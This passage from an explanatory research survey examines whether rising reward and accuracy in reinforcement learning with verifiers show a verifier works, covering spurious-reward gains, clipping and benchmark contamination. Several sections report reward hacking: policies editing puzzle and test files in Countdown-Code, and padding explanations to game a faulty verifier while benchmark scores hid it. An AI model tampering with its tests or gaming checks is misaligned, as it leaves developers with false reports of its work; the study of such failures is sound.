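In other experiments, the exploit replaces real problem-solving. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts an arithmetic puzzle inside a programming task. The policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The true reward, which the policy never sees, checks the expression against the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes the test without solving the puzzle.

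The first experiment applied reinforcement learning directly to eight off-the-shelf models. Six got better at the puzzle and did not learn to hack, although the loophole was open throughout. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. Gupta and Joshi report that the true reward for these two models plateaued while the training reward kept rising. The 3-billion-parameter model ended up hacking in about 60 percent of its responses, mainly by changing the puzzle into one it could solve.

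Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2 percent of these were hacks. That was enough to change the outcome for some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started with almost no hacking, began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and hacked in 80 to 90 percent of responses at the peak. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, hardly hacked.

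True accuracy fell in the worst cases. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3 percent of its responses, so it solved at most 3.7 percent of the puzzles. The set-up did not force this result, because a response that disabled the test and also solved the puzzle would count as solved rather than hacked. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that hacking competes with honest problem-solving and displaces it when the pressure is strong enough.

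This looks like the opposite of the "Certainly" runs, where the policy kept doing the math after it had found a way to earn reward without it. The likely reason is that the policy can use the opener and still write a full solution, while tampering with the test replaces the solution. The worked examples may have strengthened the association between tampering and lacking a solution, since o4-mini tended to cheat when it had failed to find one.

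However, conditional advantage alone would not have predicted this outcome. A hack that starts near zero and is associated with unsolved puzzles resembles the phrases that died out in the sums. One possible explanation for the hack's growth is that GRPO gives a large advantage to a lone accepted rollout, and on an unsolved puzzle that rollout may well be the hack.

A later experiment in the same environment suggests that the reward, rather than a limit on what the models can learn, causes the loss of accuracy. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a policy trained only on the faulty test again learned to exploit it quickly. Adding a second, learned reward for resembling demonstrations brought accuracy close to the level reached by training on the true reward. There was very little hacking, even though 10 percent of the demonstrations contained hacks.

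Khalifa and colleagues say that ordinary mathematical RLVR leaves "no loophole to exploit", because matching the answer is nearly the same as solving the problem. They therefore study what happens when a policy can edit its own test, which is more typical of programming agents than of answer checking. Their claim about ordinary mathematics is too strong, given the tolerance fault that Xin found and the fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues used.

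### A score that hid the exploit

Whether accuracy appears to rise also depends on how a benchmark combines its results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows this outside mathematics, using rules that allow or block actions by software agents. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the features of the request that caused it. A program could compute the true reasons exactly and score every explanation on precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of features that mattered that were cited).

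One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features can't lower the score on such a check, so the policy learned to pad its explanations, and in one run it cited eight features where three were enough. On 96 held-out cases, the faulty verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A second run ended with a true score of 0.639. Models trained on the exact reward improved to 0.838 and 0.905.

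On held-out cases of the same kind, the exploit showed up as a fall in the exact measure. A different test, in which the models explained decisions made by real, published access rules, did not reveal it in the combined score. The hacked model padded its explanations as much as before, citing nearly every feature. Its recall was 0.965, and its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of any model. Yet its F1, which balances precision and recall, was the highest at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward and 0.728 for the base model.

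The differences in the combined score are within the margin of error, so the hacked model was not reliably better, but the score alone gave no reason to suspect a hack. The benchmark happened to reward indiscriminate citation, as the faulty verifier had. Similarly, when training and evaluation share a grader, the evaluation can reward exploits of the grader's code.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In ten further runs on a second implementation, padding always left the model's true score below that of a control trained on the exact reward, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Because these gaps are relative to the control, the true score may not have fallen below its starting point each time.

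Average accuracy can hide losses in mathematics too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models were trained on their own majority answers instead of a trusted reference. Across three models, 21.6 percent of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7 percent were newly learned, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Do serious exploits end in falling accuracy?

In several runs, a serious exploit eventually brought accuracy down, but the timing varied widely, and in some runs accuracy never fell. This weakens the argument that, despite the cases above, rising accuracy at least shows that no serious exploit has taken hold so far. That argument assumes that a serious exploit will sooner or later lower accuracy.

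| Run | True accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with a tolerance fault, DAPO | Rose, then stalled | False-positive rate near 1 by about step 50; no collapse in 500 steps |
| The same fault, Dr. GRPO (a variant without division by the standard deviation) | Rose, stalled, then fell slightly | Fall began after about step 200 |
| Competition mathematics, fine-tuned verifier | Rose, then fell | Reward left the oracle near step 450; steep fall towards the end |
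| General science, fine-tuned verifier | No gain at the best checkpoint | Reward left the oracle after about step 200 |
| Puzzle with an editable test, after fine-tuning on some hacks | Fell in the worst cases | Hacking began within 100 steps |

Accuracy tends to fall when the exploit replaces the answer, as a string of gibberish does, or comes with bad habits, as "python" did. It tends to hold up when the exploit can accompany a correct solution or appears only on problems the policy could not solve anyway.

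The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a study in which a language model judged answers to MATH problems with a simple yes or no. Training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in random seed, and the policy mostly settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. In a logic task the survey also covers, training reward and true reward diverged from about step 250, but true performance levelled off instead of collapsing. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the policy never learned to exploit the leaky programming tests, which had almost no effect on held-out accuracy.

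Exploits can also take a long time to appear. Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges that score responses against a rubric. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A run that stops at step 300 with accuracy still rising might have no exploit, one that is just starting to spread, or one that is widespread but doesn't reduce accuracy.

A fall in accuracy is not always permanent. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy still dropped at first, but it began to recover after about step 100 and ended somewhat below the normal level. When the trigger worked 50 percent of the time, the policy no longer exploited it and learned almost as well as with a clean verifier.

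The published cases probably make exploits look more destructive than they are, because a collapse is easy to notice and researchers then investigate it. If accuracy keeps rising, researchers notice an exploit only if they compare the verifier's verdicts with a better check. This comparison is routine in experiments with planted faults but much rarer in ordinary training runs.

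## Why can accuracy rise when rewards are random or wrong?

Accuracy can rise under random or wrong rewards because reinforcement learning can lead a model to make better use of abilities it already has, even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. Several groups have seen this happen, though only with some models, and they disagree about how such rewards improve accuracy. Their results mainly concern the first step of the inference from two rising curves, because a verifier may have contributed nothing to the accuracy gain that seems to show that it works.

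### Six rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. They varied the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training, and the table gives its gain after 300 steps under each rule.

| Reward | Which rollouts earn it | Gain on MATH-500 |
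|---|---|---|
| True | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the commonest of 64 answers from the base model | 27.1 points |
| One example | Right answers to a single training problem, repeated throughout | 26.0 points |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of all rollouts, by coin toss | 21.4 points |
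| Format | Any with something written in an answer box | 13.8 points |

These figures come from the June 2025 version. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues repeats the gains for true and random rewards.

Most of the rewards raised accuracy within 50 steps, though random rewards took longer. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding each rollout with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, and accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain a rewarded one, so with 64 problems per step, roughly one group per step gave any learning signal. At a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and the model did not change.

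The gains were much smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, true rewards added 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect and random rewards each added just over 10. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data ended, true rewards kept a clear advantage. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the largest of these changes equals little more than one extra problem solved.

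Most other model families did not benefit from spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards, but spurious ones left its accuracy flat or lowered it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random and incorrect rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for the same Llama model or harmed it.

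### What the rise implies about the verifier

In the random-reward runs, accuracy rose by 21.4 points under a verifier that ignored the answers, so the rise cannot be evidence that the verifier was good. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If each reward is a coin toss that does not depend on the problem, the response or the earlier course of training, it carries no information about correctness, and replacing the verifier with any other would leave the probability of every possible training run unchanged.

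Random rewards do not make both curves rise, however. A fair coin rejects half of the right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, so m = f = 0.5 and J, the extra reward that a right answer gets over a wrong one, is zero. Since R = f + Ja, the training reward stays at 0.5 however accurate the policy becomes. A developer would see accuracy climb while the reward stayed flat, and would probably suspect the verifier.

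In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded a response if and only if it contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99 percent of its answers, up from 65 percent before training, so the training reward must have climbed to nearly 1. MATH-500 accuracy also rose, by at least the 15.0 points that the model gained when a prompt made it start in Python. A developer who mistook this rule for a check of correctness would have seen reward and accuracy rise together, even though nearly every wrong answer earned full reward.

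In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with decimal sums, a verifier fault triggered by the same word reduced accuracy almost to zero. The results probably differ because the models behave differently when they write code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more accurate with code than without it, so rewarding the word favoured its better answers.

Incorrect labels are even harder to explain with the simple theory. On those training problems the verifier rejects every right answer, so m = 1 and J = −f, which is negative. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that training then pushes the policy away from right answers, yet held-out accuracy rose by 24.1 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, so the reasoning in a rollout that matched one was usually mostly correct. The reward may also have worked partly like a format reward, because the verifier could match only answers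 it could extract. Gupta and Joshi infer from these results that a strong prior, meaning the tendencies a model has from earlier training, can override the prediction based on J.

### The habit that training amplified

Shao and colleagues most closely studied the habit of code reasoning, in which the model writes a program as part of its solution but can't run it. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program, generated the correct output itself, 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

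Before training, 60.9 percent of the model's MATH-500 responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of those without code. Spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65 percent to 90 percent or more, and random rewards eventually raised it to 95.6 percent. Anything that makes this model write code more often should therefore raise its score.

More frequent use of code alone accounts for only part of the gain. If responses with and without code had kept their original accuracies, raising the share with code to 95.6 percent would have lifted total accuracy from 49.4 to about 59.5 percent, or about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. This estimate is rough because the model may have been choosing code for the problems that suited it. A breakdown of the random-reward run at step 150 still suggests that the switch to code matters. Accuracy rose by 45.1 points on problems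 where the policy had switched from words to code and fell by 3.3 points where it had used code all along.

Direct interventions give better evidence of cause. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2 percent of its responses, but it was right more often without code. Under rewards that changed its strategy, almost all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code.

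Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any response that contained "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as their account predicts. Incorrect labels still gave the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder contests, so code cannot be the only useful habit. Avoiding repetition may be another, since a reward for responses that did not repeat the same string more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models and did little or nothing for the others.

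The model's low starting score also left plenty of room for such changes. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with meaningless Latin placeholder text, accuracy rose to 68.8 percent, nearly matching the result of 300 steps of random rewards. Other irrelevant prompts did not always help, but this result shows that the model could already solve many of the problems it was getting wrong. Some of its answers may have been marked wrong only because the extractor could not find them.

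### How clipping could give noise a direction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises unrewarded answers as much as it reinforces rewarded ones. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the unrewarded answers are right too. Random rewards therefore cannot raise accuracy just because most of the answers they reward happen to be right.

Shao and colleagues propose instead that the direction comes from GRPO's clipping rule. For each token, GRPO maximises

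min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the rollout's advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2.

Without clipping, the average update under random rewards is zero. The advantage does not depend on the response, so the expected gradient is the average advantage multiplied by the average gradient of ρ, and the average advantage is zero. Individual updates still change the model, but they do not favour any direction on average.

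Clipping switches off some of these updates. When a token with a positive advantage has already risen past the upper limit, GRPO stops pushing it up. When a token with a negative advantage has fallen past the lower limit, GRPO stops pushing it down. The opposite pushes remain, so they no longer cancel:

| Token's current probability | Push if advantage is positive | Push if advantage is negative | Average push |
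|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 times its old value | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 times its old value | None | Down | Down |

So far, this mechanism only returns tokens towards their old probabilities, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it is never pushed down. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down as soon as it passes 0.024. Likely tokens can therefore become still more likely, while unlikely ones have little room to grow. Over many updates, the policy should concentrate on what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes writing code, which happens to correlate with correct answers.

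Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. One was to turn clipping off. The other two each changed a batch size so that the policy made only one update per set of rollouts, which keeps ρ at 1, so clipping never applies. With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy, the use of code and the average probability of the sampled tokens. Without it, accuracy did not meaningfully improve on average.

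When clipping was switched off directly, individual runs varied greatly between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have had less opportunity to change. The experiment supports the idea that clipping makes gains more reliable, but accuracy can also rise without it, as it did in some of the unclipped runs.

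### Is the clipping effect large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate, group size and clip range, and found nearly the reverse. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was never active on more than 0.2 percent of tokens.

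They also calculate that, with the experiment's settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it. They conclude that the correction is too small to provide a useful learning signal.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the large term has no consistent direction, so its effects partly cancel, while a small correction that always points the same way adds up. In a one-dimensional random walk, a steady push one-seventeenth the size of the noise exceeds the typical accumulated noise after about 290 moves, and 300 training steps with eight updates each make 2,400 updates. The real correction may be much smaller than the bound allows, and it may not always point the same way. Still, its size alone does not refute Shao and colleagues.

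Chen and colleagues' own explanation starts from the strength of the model. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group are right. Chen and colleagues add up, over the right answers, each reward minus the group's mean reward, and treat the sum as the credit that right answers receive. A perfect verifier would give a credit of

n(G − n)/G

Coin-toss rewards give right answers a credit that averages zero, so the average loss is the full credit they would get from correct rewards, n(G − n)/G, and the variance is n(G − n)/(4G). With 8 right answers out of 16, the average loss is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 right answers, the average loss is 1.75 and the variance is about 0.44. A stronger model loses less from misassigned rewards, which would explain why its accuracy curve is smoother. Chen and colleagues also prove that when a group has more right answers than wrong ones, less of the loss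 comes from cases where rewarded mistakes outnumber unrewarded right answers as the share of right answers grows.

This explains well why some models are harmed less, but it does not explain why any model improves. The average credit for right answers is zero at every level of model strength. A strong model loses less only because it would have learned less from a perfect verifier on those problems. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with 2 right answers out of 16 has the same average loss as a group with 14.

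The experiments support a link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping. Around step 150, its updates grew out of control and its accuracy dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain. When Chen and colleagues trained on harder problems from past AIME papers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while the distilled Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B improved early on.

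These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen's math models. They are weaker evidence against contamination (test problems appearing in a model's earlier training data), because the distilled model's base and teacher both show signs of it on MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues also considered whether random rewards help by making the policy more confident. Clipping made the policy's output more predictable, and training without clipping made it more varied. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so greater confidence cannot explain all the gains.

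### Identical rollouts, different learners

Mao and colleagues tested whether a model's strength matters only through the answers it produces. If so, two models trained on the same answers with the same rewards should respond alike. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

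Mao and colleagues had each version write a set of responses to newly generated arithmetic word problems, then assigned random rewards to the responses. They trained both versions on each set, which stayed fixed during training. They ran each combination of version and set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
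|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set, although the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners. Chen and colleagues' account might explain why the later version's responses were better training material, but it cannot explain why the later version gained more from the same material.

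The best runs make the gains look larger than they typically were. In the row where the best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, that run accounted for 66.5 of the roughly 72 points gained by all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. The bottom row is better evidence because the runs other than the best still gained about 12 points on average.

In Mao and colleagues' experiments where models trained on their own fresh responses, the results again depended on how much prior training the model had. An early version, after 34 billion tokens, barely improved even with true rewards. The version from the end of general pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. The version trained on 5 billion more tokens gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. That gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between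 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

That version's average gain of 26.8 points under random rewards was also the largest among the twelve versions from the later stage of training. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. Random rewards can therefore raise accuracy in OLMo models, which appears to conflict with Shao and colleagues, but the effect can appear in one version and not in another from nearly the same point in training.

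Because Mao and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems themselves, the gains cannot all come from memorised test answers. In another experiment, they replaced each training question with random tokens. Some runs kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, while others replaced that too. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5 percent and reached 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs with the instruction. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

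The 68.5 percent is again a best result, so it is evidence that such a result is possible, not that it is typical. But no run could have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none. Most likely, training strengthened a general way the model already had of responding to math instructions. Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain from its current state under fixed limits on training, and they propose measuring it with random-reward training. They concede that the underlying change could be shallow, such as a better way of picking tokens.

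### What the disagreement leaves open

The role of clipping is unsettled, since two groups ran nearly the same experiment on the same model and reported opposite effects. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies in this dispute differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The prompt alone could matter a lot, since placeholder text added 19.4 points. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains partly to flaws in evaluation.

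Mao and colleagues show convincingly that the learner matters, but calling the difference between learners "reachability" does not explain it. Their main experiment also does not measure the influence of clipping.

These findings may be more compatible than the dispute suggests. Shao and colleagues describe random-reward runs that drift for a while before reaching a region of high accuracy and staying there. Chen and colleagues' variance formula offers a possible reason they stay, since random rewards disturb right answers less once nearly all the rollouts in a group are right. A model that can easily pick up a useful habit would reach that region more often, which would also explain why some of the runs Mao and colleagues saw jumped in accuracy while others hardly moved. The formula is symmetric, so a policy that drifts into nearly always being wrong could also get stuck, and some of the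 OLMo versions did lose accuracy. None of the three studies tests this combined explanation.

Under any of these explanations, accuracy would rise with no help from the reward, so the cause of the gains matters less for judging a verifier than the fact that they occur. The cause matters more for designing a fair comparison.

### Random rewards as a baseline

In its 2026 conference version, *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls. For example, a developer can train the same starting model with the same settings but assign rewards at random. If training with the real verifier raises accuracy no more than this control does, the rise is no evidence that the verifier's rewards helped. If it reliably raises accuracy more, those rewards carried some useful information.

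Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4, so we shouldn't attribute the full 29.1 points to the verifier. But the two runs improved in different ways, so we also can't conclude that correct verdicts caused only the 7.7-point difference. At step 150, the policy trained on random rewards used code for 410 of the 500 test problems, up from 325. With true rewards, that number had fallen to 237, and accuracy had risen strongly on problems the policy answered in words both before and after training.

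The difference also depends on when the comparison is made. At step 150 it was 13.2 points, because random rewards work more slowly. By step 300 it had shrunk to 7.7, and it might have shrunk further in a longer run. The difference could also shrink because both policies are approaching the highest score this model can reach on MATH-500, in which case it would understate how much more one of them has learned.

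The result of a control run also depends on chance. In the OLMo experiment where half the runs jumped, a developer with a single control run could have found a baseline near zero or one above 45 points. The control needs several seeds, and it should use the same prompt and clipping settings as the real run because the studies disagree about those settings.

Training with random rewards is most informative as a control when the model gains little from them. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2-7B gained a lot from true rewards but nothing from random ones. Its gain from true rewards is therefore much stronger evidence that the verifier's verdicts mattered than the same gain would be for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

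Beating the baseline does not rule out an exploit, though. A policy cannot learn to influence a coin-toss reward, so the control run contains no exploit to compare with. Training with the "Certainly" verifier from the decimal sums would probably beat the baseline, even though the policy learned to exploit that verifier.

The baseline also depends on the benchmark. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points on MATH-500 and 10.2 on AIME 2024, but the gains from spurious rewards nearly disappeared on AIME 2025. Shao and colleagues suspect that the newer questions are less similar to what the model learned in pretraining. Another possibility is that the model had already seen many of the older questions.

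## How much of a gain can come from benchmark problems seen in pretraining?

How much of a gain comes from benchmark problems seen in pretraining depends on the model and the benchmark. In one controlled experiment, planting test problems in the pretraining data raised scores after reinforcement learning by up to 4 points. The effect could be much larger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where random rewards produced the most striking gains, because the model can complete more than half of the questions word for word from a fragment. But the evidence for that case is indirect.

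A benchmark held out of the reinforcement learning run can still have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The base model was trained on trillions of tokens of web text, including code repositories that store benchmark problems alongside their official solutions. The problems in MATH-500 have been public since 2021.

### Completing a question from a fragment

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues test for this familiarity with partial prompts:

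1. They cut each question after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its length.
2. They give the model the fragment without a chat template (the markers that normally surround a user's message) and let it continue, always taking the most probable token.
3. They compare the continuation with the missing text and count exact matches. A second score, ROUGE-L, gives partial credit for words that appear in the same order.
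4. They check whether the continuation also contains the right answer to the original question.

Given the MATH-500 fragment "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B generated the original continuation, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and then the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

The table shows the results for prompts containing the first 60 percent of each question. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the contests that precede the AIME. This version of LiveMathBench dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

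| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: question completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer | Llama3.1-8B: question completed | Llama3.1-8B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The most important result is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no questions from the two newest benchmarks. If it were just good at guessing how math questions end, it should have completed some of those too.

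Longer fragments are weaker evidence that a model saw a question in pretraining, because the ending is easier to guess. Given 80 percent of each question, both models completed 5 percent of LiveMathBench questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63.8 percent of MATH-500 questions correctly from 80 percent of the text, compared with 72.2 percent from the full text, and it could sometimes have inferred the missing part. Its AMC results are harder to explain by guessing, because it scored 53.0 percent with either the full questions or 80 percent of the text, and 43.4 percent with only 40 percent.

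The comparison with Llama exaggerates the difference in how accurately the models answer from partial questions. Without a template, Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6 percent of the complete MATH-500 questions, so its low score on partial ones is weak evidence of how much it memorized. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6 percent of the questions when shown them in full and 15.0 percent when shown only 60 percent of each question. Its accuracy on the partial questions was therefore about a third of its accuracy on the complete ones, compared with about three-quarters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

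These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included many of these problems. They do not show that the model recalls the answer when given the whole question, or that a later gain in accuracy comes from recall, because a model can have memorized a question and still work out the answer.

### From exposure to a higher score

The prompt partly explains why the model started with a low score even if it had seen these problems in pretraining. With the official chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 percent of the complete MATH-500 questions, about 22 points less than without it. Its score on the 60 percent fragments fell even more, from 53.6 to 20.2 percent. The template seems to suppress recall, although it may also disrupt ordinary problem-solving.

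Shao and colleagues raised the same model's score from 49.4 to about 71 percent by training it with random rewards, which is close to what it scored before training when no template was used. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the template, which lets it retrieve what it had memorised. They attribute the retrieval to clipping's bias towards likely tokens, because the numbers in MATH-500 answers already had high probabilities before training. Chen and colleagues dispute that this bias is strong enough to matter.

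Researchers can measure the effect more directly by deliberately adding benchmark problems to the training data. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained a clean version of each model and a contaminated version, whose 25 billion tokens of text included five copies of the GSM8K test set early on. The contaminated version's advantage jumped at first, then faded to nearly zero by the end of pretraining.

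Both versions then went through GRPO on GSM8K's separate training problems, with rewards for correct answers and format. The contaminated version's advantage returned, exceeding 2 points for every model and reaching 4 points for the smallest. Since the two versions had started almost level, contamination had added about that much to the gain from reinforcement learning, which could not have been detected by checking the base model's accuracy.

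Some of the advantage carried over to GSM-Plus, a set of edited GSM8K problems that Kocyigit and Yildirim had not planted in the training data. They take this as a sign that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. It could also mean that a remembered solution helps with an edited version of the same problem.

The 2 to 4 points come from one level of contamination, so they are not an upper limit. Real leaks can involve more copies, paraphrases or worked solutions. The original Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 checkpoints may already have been trained on GSM8K, in which case the clean versions were contaminated too and the measured difference is too small. The reported error margins also do not cover variation between training runs.

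### Problems generated after the model's release

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if Qwen's gains from random rewards came from its mathematical ability, they should also appear on problems it could not have seen. They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 operations. One five-step example is

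45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A policy would almost never match such an answer exactly, so a reward of 0 or 1 would teach it very little. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, they used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The first deduction penalizes absolute error and the second penalizes relative error. In the example above, an answer of 8586 scores 0.9998, 8585 scores about 0.50, and 9000 scores about 0.48.

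Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, in separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement in both. The trained model's average reward exceeded the untrained model's average from the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Performance collapsed when the reward was inverted.

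This shows that accurate rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems, so recall cannot explain all its gains from reinforcement learning. However, the improvement is in average reward, not the share of correct answers, and a policy can earn nearly half the maximum reward with a rough estimate. The test also used the same reward as training, although exact answers always earn the highest reward, unlike under the tolerance fault that Egashira and colleagues planted.

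The failure of random rewards is harder to interpret, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more ways than being unseen. Its problems have no wording to interpret and require no choice of method, and the policy was trained on arithmetic as well as tested on it. The habit of writing code, which Shao and colleagues credit with part of the MATH-500 gain, may help little when the difficulty is carrying out ten calculations precisely. Random rewards could therefore fail here either because the model has not memorized the problems or because it has no useful habit to strengthen.

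Results on other generated problems are mixed:

- In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), random rewards on newly generated arithmetic did not improve on the starting model and often made it worse. The experiments used small instruction-tuned models. These may be poor candidates for the effect in any case, since the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from spurious rewards on MATH-500.
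- Some of the OLMo models that Mao and colleagues trained did gain from random rewards on generated word problems, so contamination is not necessary for such gains.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the better predictor is how well a model already handles the type of task, measured by whether it can solve the problems in several attempts. Its examples of strong ability without contamination come from two categories of reasoning puzzles, so they do not show how much contamination contributes in competition mathematics.

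Training on random rewards has also become a test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not improve its base model on any benchmark, while informative rewards greatly increased the model's training reward. It presents the lack of benchmark improvement as evidence that decontamination had removed the test problems from the training data. That result is consistent with clean data but does not prove it, because random rewards fail to help many models, and a contaminated model may not always respond to them.

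### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. They labelled a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if it was right both times. They used LiveMathBench as the clean comparison. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they attributed the rise mainly to format.

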